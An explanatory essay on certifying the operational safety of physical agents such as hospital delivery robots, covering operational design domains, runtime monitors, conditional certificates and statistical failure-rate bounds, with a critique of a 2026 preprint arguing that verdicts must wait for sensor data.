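# Certifying the Operational Safety of a Physical Agent: Assumed Worlds, Worst-Case Bounds and Sensor Data

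## What it means to certify a physical agent

A physical agent, such as a delivery robot, self-driving car or inspection drone, senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors or other actuators. To certify one is to make a justified claim that it has some safety property. The claim always rests on assumptions about the machine and the place where it works. Researchers disagree about when anyone can make that claim. Engineers do most of their analysis before delivery, when nobody can know who will be standing in a particular corridor at a particular time.

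*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes physical agents from software agents and from robots that only repeat fixed motions. A software agent that edits files or queries a database changes information, whereas a physical agent changes positions, velocities and contacts, and cannot always undo the change. A welding arm that repeats a fixed path is a robot but barely an agent, because its designers settled almost everything it does beforehand. An arm that chooses a grasp based on the scene in front of it, detects that the grasp failed and tries another is much more of an agent. The more a machine decides during operation, the less the people approving it know in advance about what it will do and where.

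### A hospital robot with three rooms to visit

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a service robot in an elderly-care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring them water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns the instruction into a plan. But a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the robot must not go in.

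Now put the same robot in a hospital, with a nurse giving the instruction. On some days staff have closed Room 15 for a procedure and on others they have not. The plan is identical on both kinds of day. The hospital version also needs some figures, which are illustrative and describe no real machine:

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Corridor width | 3 m |
| Robot width | 0.5 m |
| Speed | 1.5 m/s |
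| Braking deceleration | 3 m/s² |
| Reaction time | 0.2 s |

A robot in the middle of this corridor has 1.25 m free on either side. Its stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time $\tau$ it keeps its speed $v$, and after that it brakes at a constant rate $a$:

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 3} = 0.3 + 0.375 = 0.675 \text{ m}$$

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) applies the same formula to a warehouse robot and adds a fixed margin of 0.2 m.

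The example robot's figures are on the high side. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) uses a reference speed of 54 metres a minute (0.9 m/s) for a robot and 1.2 m/s for a person walking. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which simulates a robot in hospital corridors, allows up to 2.85 m/s but caps acceleration at 1.7 m/s². If its braking were limited to that rate, the example robot would need about 0.96 m to stop.

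### The world, the data and the estimate

The world state is the actual condition of the surroundings during a run, including whether staff have closed Room 15, who is in the corridor, how bright the lights are and where the furniture stands. The robot has access to this state only through sensor data, such as camera images and distance readings from a laser scanner. Noise, blocked views, calibration errors and delays all degrade these data, as *Physical AI* points out.

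The robot's software uses the sensor data to compute an estimate of the world state, such as "Room 15 open, one person eight metres ahead". The estimate can be wrong even when every component works as designed. If the closure notice is outside the camera's view, the robot may compute "open" for a room that staff closed an hour ago. Bensalem and colleagues write $w$ for the world state, $\xi$ for the sensor data and $\hat{w}$ for the estimate. The distinction between $w$ and $\hat{w}$ matters because a check on board the robot runs on $\hat{w}$, while what happens to the patient in Room 15 depends on $w$.

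Before the robot gets near the door, it cannot tell whether Room 15 is open or closed. It can still drive to Room 12 first, which is acceptable in either world. An action that is safe in every world state the agent cannot yet tell apart is called a common safe action.

The property to be certified is operational safety, which means that the agent is permitted to carry out its plan in the given state of the world. A plan to enter Room 15 is operationally safe if the room is open, but unsafe if staff have closed it, even if the robot could roll in and out without touching anyone.

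### Writing down the acceptable worlds

Approvers need to state beforehand which world states are acceptable. They usually do this with an operational design domain (ODD), the set of world states in which they have approved the agent to operate. The term comes from automated driving. ISO 34501, as quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), defines the ODD as the operating conditions that a driving system is designed for, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. It proposes using ODDs for AI systems in general.

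Bensalem and colleagues extend the idea to robots and other agents built on language models. Their ODD covers physical layout, perception conditions such as visibility, and context such as time of day and occupancy, all of which the driving standards already include in some form. It adds governance, meaning who may authorise what and in which zones, and social norms such as privacy. For the hospital robot, an ODD might require a minimum level of corridor lighting and exclude any room with a procedure in progress.

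The boundary of the ODD is less settled than its definition suggests. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers use the term loosely, for anything from the conditions they would ideally expect to the conditions they can actually specify. ISO 34503 has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the place where somebody wants to use the machine, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains. A hospital that buys a robot approved for well-lit corridors and runs it at night has a target domain wider than the ODD.

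Bensalem and colleagues define the ODD as a set of world states, but in the three-room example the robot is allowed to enter Room 12 and not Room 15 in the same world state. Whether a world state belongs to the ODD therefore depends on the robot's plan, or on part of it.

### Permission, world and motion

The nurse's errand can go wrong in ways unrelated to Room 15. Bensalem and colleagues separate three questions about the errand by what a certifier must know to answer them.

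- **Is the plan permitted?** The answer depends on the instruction, the hospital's rules and the nurse's authority. A plan that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras running fails on any day of the week.
- **Does the present world allow the plan?** The answer depends on the world state, and this is where the closed room comes in.
- **Does the motion stay safe?** The answer depends on what happens from moment to moment once the motors run. If a patient steps out half a metre ahead of a robot that needs 0.675 m to stop, neither a permitted plan nor an open Room 15 will prevent the collision.

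The information set at a given moment is everything a certifier can know at that moment. Before departure, it contains the instruction and the rules but no sensor data from the run. The world-state estimate is added once the robot has sensed its surroundings, and the robot's actual trajectory is added during the drive.

The dispute about timing concerns the question of whether the present world allows the plan. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* separates this from the question about motion, because ODD monitoring does not look at safety conditions in the way that traditional safety monitoring does. The two questions are easy to confuse, since a robot can check both while it is operating. For example, a robot that has rolled gently into a closed room has left its ODD even though it passes every collision check, while a robot in an open corridor can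 be about to hit someone when it is well inside its ODD.

Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16, makes a finer division, listing seven functions for a check that runs before each action. Two of them are to determine whether the state estimate is reliable enough to act on and whether the site allows the action in that place. Operational safety in the hospital needs both, because a rule that keeps the robot out of closed rooms does little good without grounds for trusting the estimate that a room is open.

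### What people call a certificate

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines that a system complies with regulations. Technical authors use the word more loosely. Their certificates are justified claims that a safety property holds, together with the assumptions behind them. These claims need not involve a regulator, and they are of quite different kinds.

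**A verdict on this run.** A verdict is a yes or no for one plan in one run, such as whether the robot may enter Room 15 now. In the scheme of Bensalem and colleagues, software turns sensor data into an estimate, compares the estimate with the ODD and issues the verdict. The same estimate must always produce the same verdict, which the team calls an engineering choice made for the sake of audits. If the verdict is no, the agent carries out a fallback instead, such as stopping, skipping the room or calling the nurse.

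The idea that some certification has to wait until the machine is running predates language models. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) credits Rushby with developing such a strategy in 2007 and with the later notion of "runtime certification". *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) considers "just-in-time" certification for robots that learn new tasks on the job, and presents runtime techniques as a complement to traditional ones.

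Certifying a robot can mean bounding its **failure rate over many runs**. If the robot fails each run independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, a tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would have made such a streak less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), which shares its main title with the Shanghai monograph, calculates this bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. By the same reasoning, *CORE-RL* (2026) needs about 45 failure-free episodes to "certify" a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) has a theorem with "certificate" in its name that bounds the failure probability of a fixed plan, estimated from simulated runs.

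A number like this can be correct even if the robot fails every time Room 15 is closed. Suppose, again for illustration, that staff close the room for a procedure on one run in fifty, and that the robot never checks whether it is closed and makes no other mistakes. It then enters a closed room on 2% of its runs, which is within a 5% limit, and it has about a 40% chance of getting through 45 test runs without a failure.

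Bensalem and colleagues use both kinds of claim. They give each input a binary verdict and say that a population of inputs also needs a probability. In a numerical illustration, they set the probability that the operational check works as intended at 0.90.

A **conditional certificate** is a claim, proved in advance, of the form "if this condition holds, the system is safe". For example, if the ward's door register is correct and lists Room 15 as open, the robot may enter. An engineer can establish this months ahead. During operation, a component called a runtime monitor checks whether the certificate's conditions hold, such as whether the register lists Room 15 as open this afternoon.

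Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, describe certificates of this form, which they call ConSerts. Safety experts or an authorised body issue them at development time, after manually reviewing the safety argument. Each guarantee depends on demands about the environment that nobody can verify at that stage, because the information does not exist yet. The machine therefore carries the certificate in executable form and evaluates these demands in the field, using other components' guarantees or any runtime check with a true-or-false result, such as a temperature check. Their example is a tractor that hands control of its speed and steering to whatever implement a farmer attaches. Manufacturers make too many tractors and implements for anyone to analyse each pairing beforehand.

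In robotics, *SOTER* (Desai and Ghosh, 2018) pairs a fast, uncertified controller with a slower, certified one. It guarantees in advance that a correctly built pair always meets its safety specification.

A conditional certificate states that a robot will operate safely if certain assumptions hold. Combined with a runtime monitor that checks those assumptions, it gives a verdict on a particular run. Much of the disagreement about when operational safety can be certified arises because writers have different claims in mind. Those who say certification is impossible before the robot has observed its surroundings usually mean a verdict on one run, while those who say manufacturers certify safety before delivery tend to mean a failure rate or a conditional claim. Understood this way, the two statements are compatible. Writers still disagree about whether a claim made in advance is enough to justify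 deploying the robot, and whether it should be called a certificate of operational safety at all.

### Four views

Bensalem and colleagues hold that a verdict on operational safety must wait for the run's own sensor data, because safety depends on a world state that nobody can observe sooner. Another approach is to certify against an assumed world, which is a world state or a distribution over world states taken as given before anyone observes it. This approach relies on there being little distributional shift, meaning that the situations the robot meets differ little from those behind the guarantee. Designers who do not want to rely on that look for a worst-case bound, a guarantee that holds in every world state of a stated set (the admitted worlds), however unlikely the state. A fourth approach uses a feedback policy, a rule that chooses each action from the sensor data received so far.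 On this view, engineers can prove the policy safe in advance, so that it only has to be applied during the run.

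## The case that the verdict must wait for sensor data

In a preprint released in May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can issue a valid verdict on operational safety until the agent has sensed its surroundings. An appendix sets out the argument formally. Their conclusion rests partly on a short proof that the information available before departure is not enough to determine whether the world state is inside the ODD, and partly on a judgement about which claims deserve to be called certificates. The proof has one small gap that is easy to repair, so the judgement is more open to dispute.

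### What a certifier can know, and when

The appendix describes a run as a triple $e = (p, w, x)$, where $p$ is the plan, $w$ is the world state and $x$ is the trajectory, meaning the robot's changing state and the commands its motors receive. A certifier learns about these in stages, and each stage has its own information set.

In symbols, the certifier starts with $\mathcal{I}_U$, which holds the instruction, the policies and the role of the person giving the instruction. Sensing, before the motors run, adds the data $\xi$, the estimate $\hat{w}$ and the definition of the ODD to give $\mathcal{I}_O$, and the drive adds the trajectory to give $\mathcal{I}_F$. Each set contains the one before it and something more:

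$$\mathcal{I}_U \subsetneq \mathcal{I}_O \subsetneq \mathcal{I}_F$$

(The preprint prints the symbol for "is not a subset of" in this line. That looks like a slip, because the definitions build each set out of the previous one and the accompanying remark is about strict inclusion.)

Mathematically, these are σ-algebras, and each can be thought of as the collection of yes-or-no questions that someone with the information could answer. A property is measurable with respect to an information set if someone with that information could always tell whether the property holds. Bensalem and colleagues claim that operational safety is measurable with respect to $\mathcal{I}_O$ but not, in general, with respect to $\mathcal{I}_U$. The claim about $\mathcal{I}_O$ rests on the assumption that sensor data are enough to determine the world state, which is not always true of real sensors.

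*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of checks on agents built on language models, also sorts checks by when they run, but for a different reason. It separates checks that run before execution, before each action and after the task. According to the survey, a drawback of checking before execution is that it requires a complete plan. The hospital robot has a complete plan before it leaves, but the certifier still does not know whether Room 15 is open.

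The line between $\mathcal{I}_U$ and $\mathcal{I}_O$ falls at the first observation of the world, which can come before the robot moves. A robot parked at its charger can already receive a verdict on the stretch of corridor in front of it. It cannot see Room 15 from there, so it has to drive part of the errand before its own sensors can support a verdict on that room. If the robot instead queries the ward's door register from the charger, it still relies on an observation of the world made by a member of staff.

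Thea, working robot software described in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), measures the free space in four directions before its language model decides what to do. It measures again just before the robot moves and blocks the move if no direction is admissible. This check concerns motion, so it would not keep a robot out of a closed room, but it does collect data before deciding and moving, which is the order Bensalem and colleagues want for the ODD.

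### Two runs that look the same before departure

Suppose the nurse sends the robot on the same errand on two afternoons. Room 15 is open on one afternoon, and staff have closed it for a procedure on the other. The plan, the instruction, the rules and the nurse's authority are identical, and they contain no information about what is happening in the room.

Let $u$ be the information available before departure, and let $f$ be any method that issues a verdict from $u$ alone. Since $u$ is the same on both afternoons, $f(u)$ is the same too. But the correct verdict is yes on one afternoon and no on the other, so $f$ is wrong on one of them. A better algorithm or a larger computer does not help, because $u$ does not determine the correct verdict.

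Bensalem and colleagues give this proof in a remark on the ordering of the information sets. The proof depends on there being a world in which the plan is acceptable and another in which it is not. They therefore require $\alpha > 0$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the world state lies outside the ODD, and a non-zero chance of a dynamical failure, such as a collision, inside the ODD. They call a deployment that meets both conditions "operationally non-degenerate", and consider the conditions mild enough to hold in any realistic deployment.

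The condition $\alpha > 0$ is slightly too weak, however. Imagine that staff close Room 15 every Tuesday and on no other day, and that each instruction carries the date. With one errand a day, the robot faces a closed room on one run in seven, so $\alpha$ is about 0.14. Yet anyone with a calendar can issue the right verdict in advance. The proof needs some uncertainty to remain after the certifier has used everything in $\mathcal{I}_U$. If $\alpha(u)$ is the probability of being outside the ODD given the information $u$, then a verdict based only on $u$ has an error probability of at least

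$$\min\big(\alpha(u),\; 1-\alpha(u)\big)$$

This is zero only when $u$ determines the answer. Few wards close rooms regularly enough for that, and the repaired proof applies to the hospital robot and to most other machines that work among people.

The reasoning is older than language models and does not depend on them. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves a general version, called the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, for systems of communicating agents. If a fact must be true whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must know that fact whenever it performs the action. An agent "knows" a fact here if the fact holds in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the present one, so the principle applies to a ten-line program as well as to a person. If an agent acted without knowing the fact, there would be another situation it could not tell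 apart from the present one in which it would also act, but the fact would be false.

In one of Moses's examples, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine must refuse her because it has lost its connection to the bank. If it paid her without checking her balance, it would also pay a customer with an empty account. Similarly, if the hospital robot must never enter a closed room and cannot tell whether Room 15 is closed, it must stay out. Moses's principle forbids wrongful action but permits any amount of wrongful refusal, whereas Bensalem and colleagues ask for a verdict that is correct whether it is positive or negative.

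*ADF-EA* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning for agents that operate devices, where a failed remote call may still have taken effect. It calls this "a task-specific indistinguishability argument, not a new general impossibility principle" and notes that the underlying uncertainty is a classical concern. That description also fits the hospital argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes, without a proof, that one command can have different physical consequences in different states, so nobody can judge from the command alone whether it is admissible.

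### The substitutes that the argument rejects

Bensalem and colleagues' Desideratum 2, "causal observability of operational safety", rules out two ways of certifying the robot before delivery. An engineer who accepts the points so far, but does not know whether Room 15 will be open, could still assume that it will be or design for the case in which it is closed.

Desideratum 2 starts from the fact that operational safety depends on the realised world state, which is physically unavailable until the sensors deliver data at execution time. An earlier computation can replace that observation in only two ways. It can assume the world state, which leaves the guarantee exposed to distributional shift, or it can adopt a worst-case bound, which according to the paper "blocks all non-trivially constrained execution". The paper concludes that "neither substitute constitutes a valid operational safety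 certificate."

The statement about the sensors is a matter of physics, unlike the conclusion about certificates. Bensalem and colleagues deny that their desiderata are disguised definitions and derive them from the fact that observation must precede inference. That fact supports the claim that an engineer cannot know today's world state in advance, but it does not show that she has certified nothing when she states a distribution, derives a failure rate from it and publishes both. Whether her document counts as a certificate of operational safety depends on what a hospital or regulator wants the word to cover.

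The abstract calls enforcement at a single level "categorically insufficient", but the appendix is more careful. It disclaims any logical impossibility "under all conceivable definitions" and makes the result conditional on the desiderata. Under Proposition 1, an architecture that checks both permission and operational safety before execution fails. This conclusion depends entirely on Desideratum 2, under which no computation at that stage yields a valid certificate of operational safety.

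Proposition 2 approaches the same architecture through probability. The quantity of interest is $p_{O|U}$, the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the plan has passed the check on permission. A certifier who never observes the world cannot label past runs as inside or outside the ODD, and so has no data from which to estimate this number. The proof gives such a certifier three options:

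| Option | What the certifier does | Objection in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the state | Treats every run as inside the ODD | Nobody has verified the assumption |
| Take the worst case | Plans for the least favourable world | This blocks most executions |
| Average over a prior | Weights each possible world by a probability chosen beforehand | The result is an overall average, not the conditional probability $p_{O\mid U}$ |

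The objection to averaging is the weakest of these. According to the proof, whether a plan passes the permission check carries no information about the world state, so averaging gives only the marginal probability $p_O$. But the certifier can see which plans passed and average over the possible worlds for those plans alone, which gives a conditional probability. She cannot check from her desk whether the prior is right. She could take it from last month's logs, but then the accuracy of her result would depend on how closely today resembles last month.

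The appendix states the objection to worst-case bounds in two versions, one stronger than the other. In Desideratum 2, such a bound blocks all execution that is subject to any non-trivial constraint, while in Proposition 2 it blocks "most executions". Neither version comes with a proof or an example. The hospital robot gives reason for doubt, since it could leave Room 15 out of every errand and still visit Rooms 12 and 18. Bensalem and colleagues let their own operational check block only the part of a plan that is out of bounds, and a worst-case planner could do the same.

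*SafeCommit* (2026) describes a comparable case in which a software agent has to delete temporary files and send a completion note. The agent's evidence is consistent with three possible worlds. In the first, both actions are safe. In the second, somebody has moved shared results into the folder, so deletion is unsafe. In the third, the recipient's address is out of date or was planted by an attacker, so sending is unsafe. Since neither action is safe in all three worlds, the agent delays both, but it can still inspect the files without harming anything and run further checks on the two blocked actions.

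### One run in ten outside the ODD

To illustrate the proof, suppose the hospital robot is outside its ODD on 100 out of 1,000 runs, whether because of a closed room, a dark corridor or anything else. Suppose also that these runs can't be identified from the instruction.

If the certifier always permits the plan, she is wrong on the 100 bad runs. If she always refuses, she makes no unsafe decision but blocks 900 runs that were fine. Tossing a coin gives about 50 unsafe permissions and 450 needless refusals. More generally, if she permits each run with probability $q$, her overall error rate is

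$$0.1q + 0.9(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.8q$$

which never falls below 10%. A certifier who could see the true world state on each run would make no errors of either kind.

The options in Proposition 2 correspond to these rules. Assuming that the world is inside the ODD means always permitting, and applying the worst case to the whole plan means always refusing. Averaging over a prior correctly gives 90%, but the figure is the same for every run. Turning it into a verdict requires a threshold, which then gives every run the same verdict. If the hospital requires 85% confidence, every run passes, and if it requires 95%, none does.

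Partial knowledge helps more than one might expect from the argument. Suppose half the runs are in the morning, when doctors carry out most procedures, and 90 of the 100 bad runs happen then. A rule that uses only the clock can avoid those 90 by refusing every morning run and permitting every afternoon run.

| Rule, chosen before departure | Unsafe permissions per 1,000 runs | Needless refusals per 1,000 runs |
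|---|---|---|
| Always permit | 100 | 0 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 900 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 450 |
| Refuse mornings only | 10 | 410 |

Refusing entry in the mornings leads to more mistakes in total than always permitting it, but fewer dangerous ones. If the hospital considers one wrongful entry as bad as 20 needless refusals, the weighted total of mistakes is 2,000 for always permitting, 900 for always refusing and 610 for refusing in the mornings. The proof shows that none of these rules can be perfect, but a hospital without a sensor would still have good reason to prefer one over another.

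The 10% in this example is a property of the world, whereas the 10% in Bensalem and colleagues' numerical illustration, which sets $p_O = 0.90$, is the share of cases in which the operational check itself fails. They chose that figure with reference to a published test in which leading language models missed 12.24% of direct out-of-domain queries and 70.72% of disguised ones. The test used queries to language models, not scenes in front of a robot's camera, so it is only loosely relevant to a robot in a hospital corridor.

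### A robot behind a fence

Some machines hardly ever leave their ODD. Factories fence off industrial robots to keep people away, so a fenced cell is the natural place to look for a counterexample. If nobody can get in, the probability of a person standing beside the arm is zero. The condition $\alpha > 0$ then fails with respect to people, and an engineer could issue a single verdict covering every run.

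A cell usually needs a gate, though, because workers have to bring in parts and carry out repairs. An interlock is a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. The switch is a sensor that reports one fact about the world state, and the robot's permission to move depends on its current reading. A fenced cell with an interlock therefore follows the pattern that Bensalem and colleagues describe, but with a very small ODD and a very simple estimate.

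The argument does not apply to a sealed cell without a gate, although somebody must still have checked that no technician was inside before sealing it. The fence keeps that one observation valid. Knowledge can therefore come from the way people have built the environment as well as from a fresh measurement. Moses gives an example with the same structure, in which an agent must announce the largest number held anywhere in a network. Normally it has to wait for messages from the other agents. But if the system's design rules out any number above 100 and the agent holds 100 itself, it can announce the answer immediately.

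This suggests that how recent an observation must be depends on how fast the relevant part of the world can change. Last year's observation of the ward's walls still holds. If the hospital has locked Room 15 for a month of building work, Monday's check is good until the work ends. Otherwise, a procedure can begin there within minutes, so a verdict on the room needs an observation from this afternoon. *ADF-EA* builds this into its certificates, which become unusable when they expire, when the context changes or when conflicting evidence arrives. This must happen before the agent makes a decision that relies on them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly requires deployed systems to preserve, throughout use, the assumptions behind the evidence for their safety.

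### What a certifier can still promise in advance

The proof concerns a yes-or-no verdict for each run that is computed from pre-departure information and is always correct. It does not cover failure rates, such as "The robot is outside its ODD on 10% of runs." Such a claim can be true, and an engineer can have good evidence for it before today's run begins. The two afternoons in the proof do not contradict it, because it is not about either afternoon in particular.

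Bensalem and colleagues need such numbers themselves. They calculate their overall safety figure by multiplying probabilities estimated from earlier runs, and they say that changing the language model requires new estimates. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities properly for agents built on language models. The usual statistics assume independent runs from a stable source, while each step of such an agent depends on the steps before it. For now, they regard their formulas as a target for certification, not as deployable certificates.

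A conditional certificate is compatible with the proof for another reason. An engineer can choose a rule $g$ that turns sensor data into a verdict and prove properties of $g$ months ahead, but she cannot compute the value of $g$ on data that do not exist yet. The operational check in the preprint is a rule of this kind, because the same estimate must always produce the same verdict. Similarly, the ConSerts of Schneider and colleagues leave only their demands on the environment unresolved until the machine is in the field.

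The ODD also has to exist before the run. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a way to derive an ODD from data and submit it as evidence for certification, for example under the European aviation regulator's requirements for machine learning. The same mathematical description then serves as a monitor during operation, detecting whether the system is still inside the ODD. Sensor data gives the system's current position relative to the ODD's predefined boundary, and Desideratum 2 concerns only that position.

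Engineers arrived at this division well before the preprint, mostly for practical reasons. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, observe that many unknowns can be resolved only once the system is running. They propose to move "parts of the assurance process" to that stage, so that a machine can act on its current situation and capabilities "instead of relying on worst case assumptions". Their aim is better performance, and they do not claim that assurance is otherwise impossible. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* likewise describes Rushby's runtime certification as performing certification partly at runtime. Bensalem and colleagues go further and deny that the work done before runtime can yield a certificate of operational safety at all.

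### Three layers of checks

The preprint mainly argues for an architecture, and the timing of the operational verdict is one step in that argument. Bensalem and colleagues want three separately certified layers: a user layer for permission, an operational layer for the present world and a functional layer for motion. The operational layer checks the ODD and decides how much freedom the agent gets inside it. In their care-home example, it lets the robot move along a dim corridor below a speed limit. The functional layer then supervises the motion, for instance by correcting motor commands that would bring the robot too close to a person.

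Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, so the probabilities multiply. With their illustrative values,

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU} = 0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$$

where the factors belong to the user, operational and functional layers in that order. If failing sensors pull $p_O$ down from 0.90 to 0.75, and $p_{O|U}$ falls in proportion, the product drops to about 0.71. Raising both of the other factors to 0.99 would bring it back only to about 0.77.

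Proposition 1 states that fewer than three stages are not enough. Its proof considers merging the user and operational checks, and also merging the operational check with the control of motion. In the second case, the verdict would depend on trajectory data that change at every control step, and the motion controller would have no fixed assumption to work from. This part of the proof is hard to reconcile with the errand to Room 15. The proof requires the operational verdict to be settled before the motors run, but the robot has to drive down the corridor to see the door. The solution is to issue a verdict for each part of the plan, one for the corridor and Room 12 and a later one for Room 15. The preprint allows for this, since its operational layer works both before and during execution, but the formal model has a single world state and a single verdict per run.

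No one seems to have published a reply to the preprint yet, but Bensalem and colleagues respond to some alternative views themselves. They argue that training safety into the model complements certified checks and is unlikely to replace them. They also argue that the system as a whole can have only probabilistic guarantees, not yes-or-no ones, because sensors are noisy and language models are random. They accept that running three checks in a row takes time, and limit the proposal to agents that plan more slowly than the checks run. None of these responses addresses certifying against a stated distribution of worlds or proving a rule in advance. Bensalem and colleagues reject the first approach in half a sentence of Desideratum 2, which does not mention the second.

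They also concede that their architecture certifies safety but not usefulness. A maximally conservative layer could block every action and still satisfy its certificate, and they criticize worst-case bounds for the same fault. They have no theory of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they cite experiments with a software tool called VeriGuard, in which attacks on an agent almost always failed while the agent still completed most of the tasks it could do before.

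## The case for certifying against an assumed world, and what is lost when the world differs

A hospital has to decide whether to let the robot onto a ward before the robot has sensed anything there. The verdict that Bensalem and colleagues want comes too late for this decision, because it depends on sensor data collected when the robot is already among patients. To get evidence earlier, the hospital has to assume something about the worlds the robot will meet. Relying on the runtime check also requires an assumption. The hospital will first want to know how often the check mistakes a closed door for an open one, and someone has to measure that beforehand on other doors, assuming they resemble the ones the robot will meet.

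An assumption is more useful once an engineer writes it down. If she writes that staff close Room 15 on at most one run in fifty, the ward manager can compare this with the appointments diary, an auditor can ask where the figure came from, and an insurer can price the risk. If the robot makes 40 trips a day (again an illustrative figure) and its failure rate is at most 1%, the hospital should expect up to 146 failures a year. It can weigh the cost of those failures against the cost of more testing, or of having a nurse walk beside the robot.

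In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that assesses safety for industry, argues that testers who report only that they saw no failures may have missed the rare conditions in which failures happen. DNV would prefer that they state an upper limit on the failure probability, along with the assumptions it depends on, so that others can examine and challenge those assumptions. It accepts that this evidence is conditional but still considers it valuable.

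### Proof under a model of the ward

One way to certify against an assumed world is to model the robot's surroundings and prove that the robot is safe in that model. Suppose that in the model, staff close Room 15 only between 8:00 and 12:00, and the robot's clock is never more than five minutes wrong. If the robot enters and leaves the room only while its clock reads between 12:05 and 18:00, it never finds the door closed. This short proof requires no test runs and covers every run in the model, rather than 99% of them.

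Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish a guarantee about a model from a guarantee about the real machine in its surroundings. The assumptions connect the two:

$$(\text{the model is safe}) \land (\text{the assumptions hold}) \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{the real robot is safe})$$

If an assumption is false, we can't infer from the certificate whether the robot will operate safely. A single emergency procedure at 15:00 is enough to invalidate a guarantee that covers every run. The engineer can still bound the failure rate if she knows how often the assumption is false. The robot can fail only on those runs, so if emergencies close the room on 3% of afternoon runs, its failure rate on afternoon runs is at most 3%.

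Engineers often leave such assumptions vague. Li and his co-authors collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. Safety was the most common guarantee, but the papers rarely stated their assumptions precisely enough to test. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and those about neural networks were seldom explicit. This weakens the case for certifying against an assumed world, because an auditor can't check assumptions that are vague or unstated.

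*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for tracking what a safety guarantee depends on. Engineers model the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. They give each component a contract stating what it assumes and guarantees, and support the contract with tests, a machine-checked proof or an outside assumption. The tool combines this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument for the system's safety that records where each guarantee comes from. An auditor could use this record to trace the claim about Room 15 back to the ward's timetable and the accuracy of the clock.

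### What 300 clean runs support

The alternative to a proof is to draw situations from an assumed distribution, run the robot in each of them and count the failures. If the robot completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the earlier formula for clean runs gives this limit on its failure probability $p$:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a robot completes 300 test runs without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 1% of runs. Here, 95% confidence means that a robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

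Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the version for any number of failures. If $k$ of $n$ runs fail, the bound is the largest $p$ for which $k$ or fewer failures would still have had probability $\delta$ or more:

$$\bar p = \max\Big\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \ge \delta\Big\}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 300 runs, one failure raises the bound to 1.6% and two raise it to 2.1%. The formula does not depend on the robot, so the same 300 runs are enough for a wheeled cart or for the simulated hand with 20 degrees of freedom on which Vincent and his colleagues test their methods. The controller can be hand-written or trained, and the runs can be simulated or physical.

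*CORE-RL* computes its failure rates in the same way, using the Clopper-Pearson method instead of the usual textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation. After 300 runs without a failure, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the tester had shown that the robot never fails.

Vincent and colleagues must assume that the simulator reproduces exactly what the robot will meet in use, and that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. They concede that neither assumption ever holds exactly. Independence is easy to arrange in a simulator, and *CORE-RL* does so by resetting it to a fresh random state before each run. A tester can't reset a ward this way. If she makes 300 runs in a week when Room 15 happens to stay open, she learns a lot about corridors but almost nothing about closures.

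The bound also fails if the tester tries several robots and then picks the one with the best results. Suppose a hospital tests 20 robots, each with a true failure rate slightly above 1%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes and gets the contract is about 64%. Vincent and colleagues require a correction for such comparisons. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by 20, which raises the requirement to about 600 failure-free runs per robot.

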